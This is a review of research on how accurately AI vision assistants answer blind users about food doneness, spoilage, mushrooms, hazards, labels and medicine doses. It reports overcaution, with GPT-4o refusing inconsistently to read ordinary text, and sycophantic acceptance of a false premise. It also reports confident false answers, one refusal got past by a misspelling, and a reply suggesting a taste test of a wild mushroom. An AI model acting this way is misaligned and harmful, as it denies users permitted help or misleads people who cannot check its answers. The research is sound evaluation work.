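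Web search improved accuracy only slightly. Jiang and colleagues gave one model, Qwen3.5-397B, access to text and image search. Across all 252 questions, search corrected 33 wrong answers but turned 28 right answers into wrong ones. When they used the same model to classify the failures, it attributed 111 of 157 to settling on a wrong idea early and continuing to search for support. On the spoilage questions alone, search raised the score from 10 to 13. But a search is not necessarily an independent check on an assistant's answer, because it may start from the assistant's own misreading of the photograph.

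Programs trained for one narrow job are an alternative. *Improved Classification Approach for Fruits and Vegetables Freshness Based on Deep Learning* (2022) proposed adding a detector of fresh and rotten produce to smart glasses for blind users. The detector sorted 12 sample pictures correctly, but that is too few to show how reliable it is. *Privacy Preserving Ordinal-Meta Learning with VLMs for Fine-Grained Fruit Quality Prediction* (2025) found that small vision-language models trained on ordered grades of freshness could outperform a much larger general-purpose one. A program trained on fruit wouldn't help with leftover chicken, though, so a blind user would need to know which foods it covers.

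### Whether meat is cooked

There is even less evidence on doneness. No one appears to have published a test that measures how often a current general-purpose model calls undercooked meat safe when shown pictures of raw, undercooked and fully cooked meat. The error rate for the question "Is my sausage well-cooked?" is therefore unknown.

The closest tests of general-purpose models measure whether they can identify a food or how it was prepared. *Are Vision-Language Models Ready for Dietary Assessment?* (Romero-Tapiador, Tolosana and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The commercial models identified single foods more than 90% of the time but struggled to distinguish similar cooking styles. *OmniFood-Bench* (2026) tested newer models on ingredients, portions and cooking methods. GPT-5.1 reached 87% on raw vegetables and fruit, and Gemini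 3 Flash reached 43% on packaged food.

A high score on either test would be weak evidence that a model can judge safety. A model can recognise fried chicken without being able to tell whether the middle is raw. It also can't easily compensate by inferring texture from the picture, since *FoodSense* (2026) found that vision-language models are limited at predicting smell, texture and sound from images of food. A blind cook at the stove can often judge these directly.

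Engineers have built a camera system that tracks doneness only by how the food looks. *Real-Time Cooked Food Image Synthesis and Visual Cooking Progress Monitoring* (2025) describes software that generates pictures of a dish at several stages of cooking. The user picks the one that looks right, and the software stops the cooking when the camera's view matches it most closely. The system uses no temperature probe, so it could stop while the middle of a sausage is still too cool. A blind user would also have trouble choosing a picture without a description of each one.

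*OSCAR* (2025) describes a system that helps track a blind cook's progress through a recipe by recognising the condition of the ingredients in view. The test material included 12 videos of people cooking without sight. The tests covered CLIP and SigLIP, models that score how well a picture matches a piece of text, but no chatbots. A follow-up, *Exploring Object Status Recognition for Recipe Progress Tracking in Non-Visual Cooking* (2025), found that the models made mistakes because pots and utensils hid the food, steam blurred the view, or ingredients hardly looked different from one step to the next.

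Those problems would presumably affect a question about doneness too, but the task was different, because a model can recognise that a cook has reached the frying step without deciding whether the food has fried for long enough.

A useful test of doneness would pair each photograph with a thermometer reading from the same piece of meat. If people labelled the pictures by eye instead, a model that made the same mistakes as them could score 100%. Models would be unlikely to score very well against thermometer readings, because colour is a poor guide to temperature, but the test would still show how often they give a verdict when they should abstain.

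### Wild mushrooms

Wild mushrooms are a harder case than sausages because some poisonous species closely resemble edible ones, and eating the wrong one can be fatal. No published study appears to report how often current general-purpose models label poisonous mushrooms as edible. Jiang and colleagues print one full reply about mushrooms, from Qwen3.5-397B with web search, to a user who asked which wild mushrooms in a basket were edible and which were poisonous. The reply identified the large white one as a shaggy mane and described the species as "excellent edibles when young and fresh". It also warned that photographs are not reliable enough for deciding what to eat, listed the death cap and the destroying angel as deadly lookalikes, and recommended showing the mushrooms to a local expert.

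Those warnings are sensible, but other parts of the reply undermine them. Near the end, it stated that the shaggy manes "appear to be correctly identified", although the only identification was its own. It also suggested eating a tiny amount first, which is a dangerous way to test a mushroom that might be a death cap. Someone listening to the reply would hear that the mushrooms were good to eat before hearing most of the reasons not to eat them.

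### Hazards around the home

Researchers have tested models much more thoroughly on hazards such as trailing cables, wet floors and unattended stoves. *TSHA* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 1,707 questions about indoor scenes. Some questions asked whether a picture showed any hazard, and others asked the model to pick the correct description from four. The rest were open-ended and asked the model to describe the hazards in a panorama or an AI-generated video. The table gives percentage scores for three of the models.

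| Model | Is there a hazard? | Pick one of four | Describe the hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 90.6 | 92.0 | 66.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 75.6 | 86.8 | 76.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.9 | 55.0 | 76.3 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than random guessing on the yes-or-no questions but described hazards about as well as Claude, so it could evidently recognise many of them. The questions included pictures of ordinary rooms to catch false alarms, and Gemini may have called too many of these rooms hazardous. A problem with the format of its answers could also explain the low score. Yu and colleagues report only accuracy for these questions, so readers can't tell false alarms from missed hazards.

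InternVL3-8B, a small open model, had the opposite pattern, doing very well when it had options to choose from and noticeably worse when it had to find the hazards itself. The size of the drop is uncertain because the last column uses different scenes and more lenient marking by GPT-4o. But Yu and colleagues found that several other strong models also did better with options. This matters because a blind person who asks "Is anything here dangerous?" doesn't give the model a list of hazards to choose from.

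The test also barely covers food itself. Yu and colleagues sorted 12,720 mentions of hazards into types, and only five fell under food spoilage or wasted energy. Another 1,153 were about unattended cooking, stoves or ovens. A good score might therefore be some evidence that a model can spot a pan left on the heat, but not that it can tell whether the chicken in the pan is cooked.

Models have done much worse when they had to look for hazards themselves. *HomeSafeBench* (2025) placed them in simulated homes, where they moved from room to room and reported the hazards they saw. The best model had an F1 score of about 35%, against 98% for a human inspector. F1 combines the share of reported hazards that are real with the share of real hazards that are reported. Some of the gap may be due to the models choosing poorly where to go and look. When someone uses an assistant on a phone, the person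 makes those choices.

The models' main weakness was missing hazards rather than inventing them. When they reported a hazard, it was much more likely to be real than their overall scores suggest. For a blind user, a missed hazard can have the same effect as being wrongly told the room is safe. If the assistant describes a kitchen but leaves out the cable across the floor, the user has no reason to step carefully.

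## Tests on photographs and videos taken by blind people

Researchers mostly test vision-language models on pictures that are clearer than the ones blind people take. In *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it*, Hildebrandt (2026) describes how Anders Søgaard, a computer scientist at the University of Copenhagen, looked through the standard tests with colleagues before designing a new one. They kept finding pictures by sighted photographers that had a clear subject and were paired with a short question and an obvious answer.

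A blind photographer may not know that the small print is blurred, the packet is upside down or half the label is outside the frame. A hand can cover the brand name, shiny packaging reflects the light, and labels on tins and bottles curve away from the camera. Sometimes the subject is missing from the photograph. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which only 46% of 265 photographs of medicine packaging from blind users were legible.

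Much of the evidence comes from VizWiz, a public collection of more than 31,000 photographs that blind people took to ask a question about them. They spoke the questions aloud, and crowd workers wrote short answers or marked the question as unanswerable. *Selectively Answering Visual Questions* (Eisenschlos, Maina and colleagues, 2024) reproduces one that the crowd workers couldn't answer from the photograph: "Can you please tell me what the oven temperature is set to?"

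Researchers released VizWiz in 2018. Phone cameras have improved since then and some apps now help with aiming, so today's photographs probably have fewer flaws.

### A survey about photographing products

Garg and colleagues studied one everyday task, identifying packaged products such as food, toiletries and cleaning supplies. In March 2025 they surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people in the United States who regularly used AI to describe pictures. More than 80% had a bachelor's degree or higher, so they are probably not typical of blind people.

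About three-quarters used AI to identify products at least once a week, and half used a remote sighted helper that often. Over two-thirds relied mostly or entirely on AI to read food labels. The share was 37% for allergen information and 45% for medicine labels, although several apps warn against relying on them to read medicine labels.

These habits don't quite match what people said about safety in general. When safety mattered most, 54% leaned towards human help. Privacy may explain part of the difference, since medicine labels are very personal and 56% leaned towards AI when personal privacy mattered most.

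Two-thirds of those who answered the question said taking a good photograph was the hardest part. Most people needed two or three attempts, and nearly half needed two to four minutes to get the information they wanted.

Participants had mixed opinions of the apps' help with aiming the camera. Seeing AI beeps as a barcode comes into view. Fourteen people praised this feature, and 27 criticised it or had mixed feelings. Be My AI comments on a photograph only after the user has taken it. One participant complained that it isn't enough to call a photo poor, because "you have to tell someone how to fix it". Only six of the 86 were very or extremely confident that they would know why a photograph had failed.

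The most common error people reported was a missing detail. One person wanted to know whether a packet contained pork chops or neck bones and heard only that it was a package of meat. Completely invented descriptions were the least common error.

Users could easily catch absurd mistakes, such as green beans described as spark plugs, but other mistakes were believable, such as frozen shrimp described as frozen chicken. One participant's tool described tinned pears as peaches, to which the participant's husband is very allergic. That error would only have led him to avoid the pears, but describing peaches as pears could have caused an allergic reaction, and tins of the two fruits feel the same.

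More than half of the participants said they rarely or never check product descriptions with a sighted person, so their reports probably leave out many errors such as confusing pears and peaches.

### Accuracy on clear and flawed pictures

Garg and colleagues tested four models on VizWiz photographs of products to measure errors that users might not notice. Two were commercial models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and two were open models from 2024, Llama 3.2 90B and Molmo 72B. GPT-4.1 is the most relevant here because Be My AI, Seeing AI and ChatGPT all used GPT-4 family models at the time.

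The team started with photographs that at least three of five crowd workers could describe, and kept those that showed a single packaged product. They recorded each product's type, brand and variety, such as "kidney beans", "Great Value" and "light red". If the researchers couldn't agree on what a picture showed, they dropped it. This left 729 clear pictures and 1,130 with flaws.

Each model wrote a caption for every picture, and four researchers checked all 7,436 captions by hand without knowing which model had written them. A caption counted as correct if it contained all the recorded details and no serious error. The table gives the percentage of correct captions.

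| Flaws in the picture | Pictures | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 98.5 | 95.7 | 86.1 | 86.8 |
| Any | 1,130 | 74.9 | 71.7 | 44.1 | 36.1 |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3 | 79.0 | 49.7 | 51.7 |
| Bad framing only | 250 | 83.6 | 76.4 | 55.6 | 49.6 |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1 | 87.3 | 70.9 | 34.5 |
| Blur and bad framing | 242 | 71.1 | 67.8 | 36.4 | 35.5 |
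| Blur and rotation | 75 | 57.3 | 66.7 | 36.0 | 18.7 |
| Bad framing and rotation | 146 | 77.4 | 70.5 | 47.3 | 28.1 |
| All three | 132 | 63.6 | 65.2 | 27.3 | 15.9 |

GPT-4.1 failed to identify the product in about one in 66 clear pictures and one in four flawed ones. People had identified every product in the set, so even the flawed pictures contained enough information to do so.

Too few pictures had glare, darkness or an obstruction for the team to analyse these flaws separately. Curved labels made little difference on their own, although survey participants had complained about them.

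Flaws often occur together, and 59% of the flawed pictures had more than one. Garg and colleagues used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how much each factor changes the odds of a correct answer. For GPT-4.1, blur alone cut the odds by about 94%, from roughly 61 to 1 to just under 4 to 1. In terms of accuracy, that is a fall from 98% to 79%. Bad framing alone cut the odds by about 92%. If each flaw did the same damage regardless of the other, the odds for a picture with both would be:

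$$61 \times 0.062 \times 0.082 \approx 0.31$$

That corresponds to an accuracy of only 24%, but GPT-4.1 got 71% of these pictures right. A second flaw therefore lowers accuracy less than the first, perhaps because it often hides details that the first had already hidden. GPT-4.1 still did worse on pictures with several flaws, getting 69% of them right, compared with 83% of those with one.

The wrong captions were sometimes very specific. Only GPT-4.1 correctly identified a blurred tin of kidney beans. Gemini described it as sliced strawberries in syrup, including a Dole logo and a picture of the fruit, while Llama misidentified it as tomato soup and Molmo as turkey chili. A blind listener would have had little reason to doubt any of these captions, because each describes an ordinary tin of food.

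A small movement of the camera can change a model's answer. In one photograph of Mucinex, a cough medicine, the box was blurred and sideways, and half of the "M" was outside the frame. None of the four models identified it. In a second photograph, the box was still blurred and sideways but the whole "M" was visible, and three of the four models identified it. This is only one pair of photographs, but it suggests that taking another photograph from a slightly different position is a better check than asking again about the first one.

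The test counts leaving out a flavour the same as naming the wrong medicine, so GPT-4.1's 25% failure rate on flawed pictures doesn't measure how often it makes dangerous errors. The test also didn't cover expiry dates or ingredient lists, which the researchers couldn't read reliably themselves.

Many of a blind person's photographs are clear, so the 75% figure doesn't represent all of them. Before the researchers picked out the product photographs, crowd workers had clearly marked 2,599 describable photographs containing text as free of flaws and 5,432 as flawed. If product photographs had the same mix, GPT-4.1 would get about 83% right. This rough estimate leaves out borderline photographs and those that people couldn't describe.

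### What models do when the picture can't answer

The product test gave models no credit for admitting they didn't know, and the prompt told them to avoid vague language. A caption such as "a white tin with a label too blurred to read" would have counted as a failure, even though it would be much more useful to a blind cook than one about strawberries.

*Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* (Huh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) directly tested whether models abstain when a question can't be answered. For each of 600 VizWiz questions, the researchers collected a detailed answer from an experienced human describer and from each of six models, giving a dataset of 4,200 answers called VizWiz-LF. Of the 600 questions, 230 had been marked unanswerable by a majority of crowd workers.

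The models date from 2023 or thereabouts, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

Huh and colleagues tried several ways of getting the models to abstain:

- An abstention instruction told the model not to answer if the picture was too blurred, dark, bright, obstructed or badly framed, or if the thing the user asked about wasn't visible.
- In self-correction, the model answered, looked for problems in its own answer and then revised it.
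- In self-consistency, the model answered five times and GPT-4 picked the answer that agreed best with the others.

The table shows the percentage of the 230 unanswerable questions on which each model admitted that it couldn't answer.

| Model | No special prompt | Abstention instruction | Self-correction | Self-consistency | Instruction and self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 82 | 88 | 70 | 77 | 87 |
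| Qwen-VL-Chat | 42 | 84 | 62 | 40 | 86 |
| BLIP-2 | 16 | 73 | 10 | 9 | 73 |
| Gemini | 14 | 51 | 24 | 13 | 54 |
| LLaVA | 14 | 74 | 23 | 29 | 74 |
| InstructBLIP | 10 | 72 | 5 | 5 | 66 |

Without a special prompt, Gemini and LLaVA answered 86% of the unanswerable questions instead of abstaining. InstructBLIP, the model inside VisPercep, answered 90%, which may help explain why VisPercep never abstained in the test on fresh and rotten food. GPT-4V did far better, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for it. The model abstained on 82% of the questions according to the abstention test, but on 59% according to a separate breakdown of its answers.

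The 86% figure is the study's closest measure of a hallucination rate, but it probably overstates how often the models made things up. The human describers answered 99 of the 230 questions that crowd workers had marked unanswerable. Crowd workers work quickly, and a patient describer can sometimes read a label that they gave up on. An answer that combined a guess with an admission, such as suggesting pasta sauce from the colour but adding that the label was illegible, could count as an abstention, even though a hurried listener might remember only the guess.

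Plain instructions worked much better than the more elaborate methods. Self-correction helped some models and made others worse. Self-consistency, which takes the most common of several answers, reduced abstention in five of the six models, presumably because a model that guesses once usually guesses again, so guesses outnumber the occasional "I can't tell".

Huh and colleagues also asked 20 blind and low-vision people and 20 sighted people to rate answers from GPT-4V, Gemini and the human describers. Sighted people who could see the photographs gave Gemini significantly lower marks for correctness than the other two. Blind raters, who could only judge how plausible the answers were, gave high marks to all three, averaging 0.84 out of 1.

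In interviews, the blind raters said that they found an answer more believable if it was detailed and less believable if it expressed uncertainty. GPT-4V and the human describers often expressed uncertainty but Gemini rarely did, so the raters trusted Gemini's short, confident answers more than they should have. An assistant that admits uncertainty may therefore seem less reliable than one that guesses.

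### Calibration and selective answering

An assistant could better decide when to abstain if it had a good estimate of how likely each answer was to be right. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives with 75% confidence are right about 75% of the time.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated assistant answers 100 questions about tins (the numbers are invented):

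| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 38 | 2 |
| 75% | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 10 |

If the assistant gives every answer, the user hears 22 wrong ones. If it answers only when its confidence is above 70%, the user hears 12 wrong answers and misses 10 correct ones. With a 90% threshold, the user hears only 2 wrong answers but misses 40 correct ones.

If the assistant gave all 100 answers a confidence of 95%, the user would expect 5 mistakes but get 22, and no confidence cut-off could separate the correct answers from the wrong ones.

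Researchers call this approach selective answering. The system gives each answer $a$ to a question $q$ a score $s(q,a)$ and answers only if the score is above a threshold $\tau$:

$$s(q,a) > \tau$$

Eisenschlos and colleagues compared four ways of calculating the score on VizWiz photographs. One used the probability that the model assigned to its own answer. The other three had the model answer the same question ten times, then measured how often the most common answer came up, how many different answers there were, or how similar the answers were in wording. The last of these, a new score called Avg BLEU, allows for the same answer being worded differently, as in "system restore" and "a system restore message".

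LLaVA 13B, the best of the models that could see the photographs, answered only 34% of the questions, and 61% of those answers were correct. With Avg BLEU as the confidence score, it could reach 80% accuracy by giving only the most confident third of its answers, which would cover about 11% of all the questions. With the model's own probability as the score, it could give only about a fifth of its answers at the same accuracy.

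These figures somewhat understate the accuracy of even 2023 models, because the researchers counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched a crowd worker's answer. More lenient matching raised measured accuracy by up to eight percentage points in a follow-up analysis.

Repeating a question gives a user some indication of whether LLaVA's answer is correct. If you picked one correct and one incorrect answer at random, the correct one would have the higher repetition score about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

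A good test score is reassuring only if the assistant is also well calibrated on safety questions, such as whether food is cooked. An assistant could be well calibrated when identifying tins of beans and badly overconfident about whether sausages are cooked, since it can learn from millions of pictures of labels but probably few pictures of meat with a known internal temperature.

### Questions about things that aren't in view

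Blind people sometimes ask about something that is outside the camera's view or isn't there. Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues (2025) tested models on such questions in *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users*, as part of the new evaluation that Søgaard helped to design. They first surveyed 106 people with visual impairments, who complained most often about inaccuracy and the difficulty of checking answers. They then tested 12 open models on tasks based on the responses.

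For one task, the team wrote 882 questions about 98 videos of household objects that blind and low-vision people had recorded. The questions were about an object's appearance, its position, or something that wasn't in the video. For the last type, the correct answer was that the video didn't contain enough information, but a model answered "Amazon" to one such question, "What does this parcel say?"

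Another AI model rated each reply against the reference answer, so the scores below are average ratings out of 100 rather than exact percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Appearance | Position | Not in the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video | 78.2 | 63.4 | 7.7 |
| VideoChat-Flash | 72.4 | 64.1 | 9.2 |
| Qwen2-VL | 71.9 | 58.5 | 12.6 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 68.7 | 63.3 | 17.7 |
| InternVL2.5 | 67.7 | 59.4 | 9.0 |
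| Phi-3.5-Vision | 61.4 | 46.3 | 10.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 56.0 | 49.7 | 13.4 |

LLaVA-Video was the best model at describing visible objects but the worst at reporting that something wasn't there. A model that scores well on ordinary questions may therefore still answer when it should abstain. When prompted to express uncertainty, some models improved modestly, while others expressed uncertainty about questions they could have answered.

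Søgaard told Hildebrandt that the hardest questions get the most confident answers. The published scores don't measure confidence, so they can't confirm this, but they show that the models usually gave a concrete answer when there was nothing to base it on.

Karamolegkou and colleagues also found that models were much worse at recognising equipment made for blind people. The models scored between 52 and 70 on everyday objects, but only between 21 and 44 on assistive ones. One model described a liquid level indicator, which warns a blind person that a cup is nearly full, as a measuring cup. A model might similarly fail to recognise a talking thermometer when a blind cook asks where it is.

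Accuracy also depends on the language of the question. The nine models that the team tested answered 40% to 76% of VizWiz questions correctly in English. When the team translated 500 of the questions into 34 other languages, accuracy fell to 17% to 45%. Machine translation errors explain part of the drop, since human checkers found mistakes in about 16% of a sample. But PaliGemma dropped from first place (76%) to last (17%), and often replied in English whatever the language of the question. It had trained on VizWiz data, so its high English score may be a poor guide to how it would handle new photographs.

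All of these were open models from 2024 or early 2025. *VIABench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) included stronger commercial models. It used 530 videos that visually impaired people had posted online and 231 that sighted people had staged. In the question-answering task, models had to answer using only the part of the video before the question.

GPT-5 scored 62.9 out of 100 on these questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.8 and GPT-4o 56.6. The best open model tested, InternVL3.5-8B, scored 39.5. The open models were all fairly small, so we can infer little about the largest ones from these scores. GPT-5 also marked the answers, including its own, which may have worked in its favour.

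One person standing on a fixed staircase mistook it for an escalator and asked why it wasn't moving and whether there was a power cut. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that the person was on ordinary stairs with escalators on either side. InternVL3.5-8B suggested a malfunction, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B suggested that the escalator might be out of service.

The open models' replies look like sycophancy, since they accepted the user's mistaken assumption even though the video contradicted it. A similar question in a kitchen might be "How much longer do these sausages need?" when the camera shows a pan of carrots.

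Liu and colleagues conclude that commercial models are much better at rejecting false assumptions in questions. Their examples support this, but they didn't measure how often each model answered such questions correctly.

In another of their examples, a user asked how much time was left on a washing machine whose display was hard to read. GPT-5 responded with directions for moving the camera closer and aiming it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a commercial model, guessed that 25 minutes remained, which was wrong. The two open models replied only that the panel showed the remaining time, which is useless to someone who can't see it.

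The same mistake with an oven dial or a thermometer could be dangerous, because both "68°C" and "78°C" are believable temperatures for a sausage.

VIABench also tested whether models warn users about a bad view without being asked. When the camera pointed at the sky or the picture was overexposed, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 63.6, GPT-4o 52.1 and GPT-5 42.9. InternVL3.5-8B scored 49.7, so the commercial models had no clear advantage here. When something partly blocked the camera, no model scored above 29. The scores depend on both the timing and the content of the warning, and the commercial models had to judge from single frames, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, users can't count on an assistant to tell them that a thumb is covering part of the lens.

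### The cost of abstaining more often

An assistant that refused every question would never give a false answer, but it would be useless. Any method that makes a model abstain more often is likely to also block some correct answers.

The table shows roughly how many more VizWiz-LF questions each model declined after receiving the abstention instruction, calculated from the rates that Huh and colleagues report.

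| Model | Extra unanswerable questions declined (of 230) | Extra answerable questions declined (of 370) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 138 | 65 |
| BLIP-2 | 131 | 85 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 97 | 67 |
| Gemini | 85 | 54 |
| InstructBLIP | 143 | 133 |
| GPT-4V | 14 | 38 |

LLaVA appropriately abstained on about two more questions for every answerable question it stopped answering. GPT-4V already abstained often, so the instruction mostly made it refuse questions that it could have answered. These counts are only a guide, because some of the lost answers would have been wrong and some of the "unanswerable" questions did have answers.

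Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on what a mistake costs. Let $p$ be the probability that an answer is correct, $b$ the benefit of a correct answer and $c$ the harm from a wrong one, and count an abstention as zero. Answering is better than abstaining on average only if:

$$p \times b > (1-p) \times c, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

If mixing up two flavours of soup is about as bad as getting the right one is good, the assistant should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. If wrongly saying that chicken is safe to eat is 99 times as bad as a correct answer is good, the assistant should be at least 99% sure before saying so. GPT-4.1 did not reach 99% even when reading product labels in clear photographs.

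A single threshold for all questions will therefore be too strict for soup or too lenient for chicken. But if the threshold is stricter for safety questions, people who keep hearing "I can't tell" may switch to an assistant that guesses. The blind raters' trust in Gemini's confident answers suggests this is a real risk.

A model that abstained perfectly in these tests might still wrongly say that the sausage is cooked. The tests' unanswerable questions mostly involve a bad picture or an object that isn't in view, and the abstention instruction in VizWiz-LF covered only those cases. That instruction would not require a model to abstain when shown a good photograph of a browned sausage.

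## Use recorded in daily life

The diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, the source of the sausage question, recorded what 20 people asked during two weeks of daily life, whereas test sets use questions that researchers chose. The study took place between October and December 2024. Thirteen participants were blind and seven had low vision. They were aged 19 to 75, and all but two lived in the United States.

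Participants used VisionPal, an app the researchers built to work like Seeing AI. VisionPal used the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants took a photograph, received a one-sentence description and could then ask questions about the picture. In a short survey afterwards, they reported how satisfied they were and how much they trusted the information. They made 551 entries, about two-thirds of them in living spaces, and asked 626 follow-up questions in 375 of the entries. The researchers then compared the model's replies with the photographs.

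### Good descriptions, worse answers

The researchers found no hallucinations in the first description for 505 entries (91.8%), and only one in most of the rest.

This was a big improvement on the results of an earlier diary study from the same laboratory. In *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications*, Gonzalez, Collins and colleagues (2024) gave 16 people an app based on a Microsoft captioning model that could describe a photograph but not answer questions about it. Only 32% of its descriptions matched how a person would describe the scene. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because a description can contain nothing false and still leave out what a person would mention, but the gap is too large for this to explain it fully.

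GPT-4o did much worse on follow-up questions. The researchers judged that 549 of the 626 could be answered from the photograph and graded GPT-4o's replies to those.

| Reply | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 311 | 56.6% |
| Incomplete, but nothing false | 35 | 6.4% |
| Partly true and partly false | 43 | 7.8% |
| Entirely false | 79 | 14.4% |
| Abstention | 59 | 10.7% |
| Ignored the question | 4 | 0.7% |
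| No reply because of a technical fault | 18 | 3.3% |

In total, 122 replies contained false information. That is 22% of the answerable questions and 26% of the 468 answers users received.

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues connect the drop to other research in which models became less reliable as conversations grew longer. Length may contribute, but most of these conversations were short, averaging fewer than two questions. A simpler explanation is that follow-up questions are harder to answer. A one-sentence description can mention the large, obvious things and skip the rest, but answering a question about cooking time requires reading an exact number, however small the print.

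The 91.8% also depends on the descriptions being short. The team had instructed GPT-4o to keep each one to a single sentence. If descriptions had five sentences, each with a 91.8% chance of being free of errors, and errors were independent, only about 65% of the descriptions would have no errors.

### Which questions went wrong

Accuracy depended heavily on what the user wanted to know.

| Type of question | Number | Result |
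|---|---|---|
| Reading text or graphics | 156 | 41% correct or incomplete, 35% with false information, 18% abstentions |
| Identifying something | 121 | 58% correct |
| Checking a guess, such as "Is there orange juice?" | 104 | 68% correct |
| Visible features, such as colour or shape | 86 | 77% correct |
| Finding where something is | 21 | 32% with false information |

The other 61 questions asked for a general description.

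Questions about text were the most common and got the least reliable answers. GPT-4o answered 118 of the 156 text questions, and 54 of those answers (46%) contained something false. In the product test by Garg and colleagues, GPT-4.1 identified 98.5% of products in clear photographs, but it is a newer model. Naming a product is also easier than reading its instructions, because the brand is in large letters and the model can often guess the rest from the packaging. A cooking time is usually in small print, and the model can't work it out from the rest of the packet.

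The sausage question belongs to the visible features group, which had the best results. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues quote the question but not GPT-4o's reply, so readers can't check whether the reply was correct. They also graded replies against the photograph. If the sausage looked brown and the model called it well cooked, a grader could reasonably have marked the answer correct without knowing how hot the middle was. The 77% therefore measures how often GPT-4o described visible features correctly, not how often it was right about safety.

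### Mould, cooking times and medicine doses

The study's clearest false safe answer was about the mouldy cheese: "No, there is no visible blue mold on the cheese." The friend who spotted the mould may have looked at the cheese itself rather than the photograph, so the photograph, the model or both could be at fault. The word "visible" qualified the reply, but someone deciding whether to eat the cheese would probably take it as a plain "no".

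Cooking instructions were a recurring problem. One participant wanted help following the recipe on the packaging of a stuffed turkey. Another often photographed packets to get the cooking instructions, and some replies gave the wrong number of servings or left out the cooking time. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues report that users often received wrong temperatures, times or quantities, though they don't count these cases separately.

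A wrong cooking time is more dangerous than a missing one, because the cook knows to ask again when the time is missing. This matters particularly for food such as frozen breaded chicken, which can look cooked while the inside is raw. If the packet gives 40 minutes and the assistant reads out 20, the cook could follow every step carefully and still serve undercooked chicken. The grading scheme classes such a reply as "partially incorrect" when the other steps are right. For safety, it may be worse than a wholly false answer, because the correct steps make the wrong number more believable.

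The study also found errors in medicine doses, such as 100 mg read as 200 mg or the reverse. A listener can't catch this error by judging whether the dose sounds plausible, since many medicines come in both strengths. The researchers don't report that anyone took a wrong dose.

Older tools also had trouble reading medicine labels. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues cite a 2021 test in which Seeing AI and OrCam, a wearable camera, read every word in printed material such as magazines but only 13% of words on curved surfaces such as pill bottles. Newer models handle curved packaging much better when they only have to name the product. The diary study suggests that they still had trouble with the numbers on the label in late 2024.

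GPT-4o abstained 59 times, mostly for reasons other than doubt about what it could see. Of these, 28 were requests to read text, usually refused because the model treated the content as sensitive, and 15 were requests to identify people or objects. Its refusals were also inconsistent. It read one man a complete letter about his salary but refused to read similar details to another participant. Another user accidentally got past a refusal by misspelling a request.

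Refusals were a poor guide to whether a picture was legible. The same model could refuse to read an envelope and yet answer confidently about text too blurred to read. A blind user who has heard it refuse several times might well conclude that it answers only when it can read the text, and trust the next dose it reads out more than they should.

### Trust compared with correctness

Participants gave the information an average trust rating of 3.76 out of 5, close to "trustworthy", and an average satisfaction rating of 4.13. Of the 446 entries with a completed survey, 26 (6%) received one of the two lowest trust scores, and 31 (7%) received one of the two lowest satisfaction scores.

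These figures aren't directly comparable with the 22% of replies that contained false information, because people rated whole entries and the researchers graded individual replies. An entry with an accurate description, two good answers and one bad one could deserve a decent score. Even so, there were far more false replies than low ratings.

The most likely reason is that people can only lower their scores for errors they notice, which they usually do by acting on the answer or asking a sighted person. One woman, for example, gave a low trust score after the model gave the wrong location for a button on a car stereo.

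A rough calculation gives an idea of how many errors might have gone unnoticed. Suppose that a fifth of the rated entries contained a false statement, and that people gave a low trust score whenever they noticed one. Since only 6% of entries received such a score, they would have noticed fewer than a third of the errors:

$$\frac{0.06}{0.20} = 0.3$$

The real share could be higher, because some people forgave errors. One passenger got an inaccurate answer about the buttons above his aeroplane seat, but it helped him begin to make sense of them, and he spoke warmly about the experience. Participants may also have been comparing GPT-4o with worse tools they had used before, or being polite to the researchers. For these reasons, a high rating is not good evidence that an answer was right.

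Trust ratings also varied by setting, in a way that fits this account. Users gave one of the two lowest trust scores in about 12% of entries made at work and 7% of those made while travelling, settings where people tend to notice errors quickly. However, there were fairly few entries from work, and people may have asked harder questions there.

In the earlier study, ratings also differed from accuracy in the opposite direction. Gonzalez and colleagues found that people could sometimes get what they needed from a poor description because they knew their own homes and roughly what was in front of the camera. Participants were also much more sceptical, rating the old captioning app an average of 2.43 out of 4 for trust and 2.76 out of 5 for satisfaction. The team designed the trust scale to measure whether people would act on a description.

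The older app may have been safer in one respect, because its frequent, obvious mistakes reminded people not to rely on it. GPT-4o is far more useful and makes fewer obvious errors, but users may stop looking for the less obvious ones. One woman in the newer study gradually stopped checking its answers after hearing many that seemed accurate.

A run of good answers is weaker evidence than it feels. An assistant that is right 77% of the time, the rate for visible features, will give five right answers in a row about 27% of the time if its errors are independent:

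$$0.77^5 \approx 0.27$$

And that assumes the user knows all five were right. If nobody checked them, the run might include an error or two.

Several participants wanted the model to state its uncertainty. One suggested wording such as "I can't be too sure, but based on what I see, this is probably...". In the experiment by Huh and colleagues, blind raters found answers less believable when the wording expressed doubt. This is compatible with what the participants wanted, because people are often right to trust an uncertain answer less.

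### How far the diary results carry over

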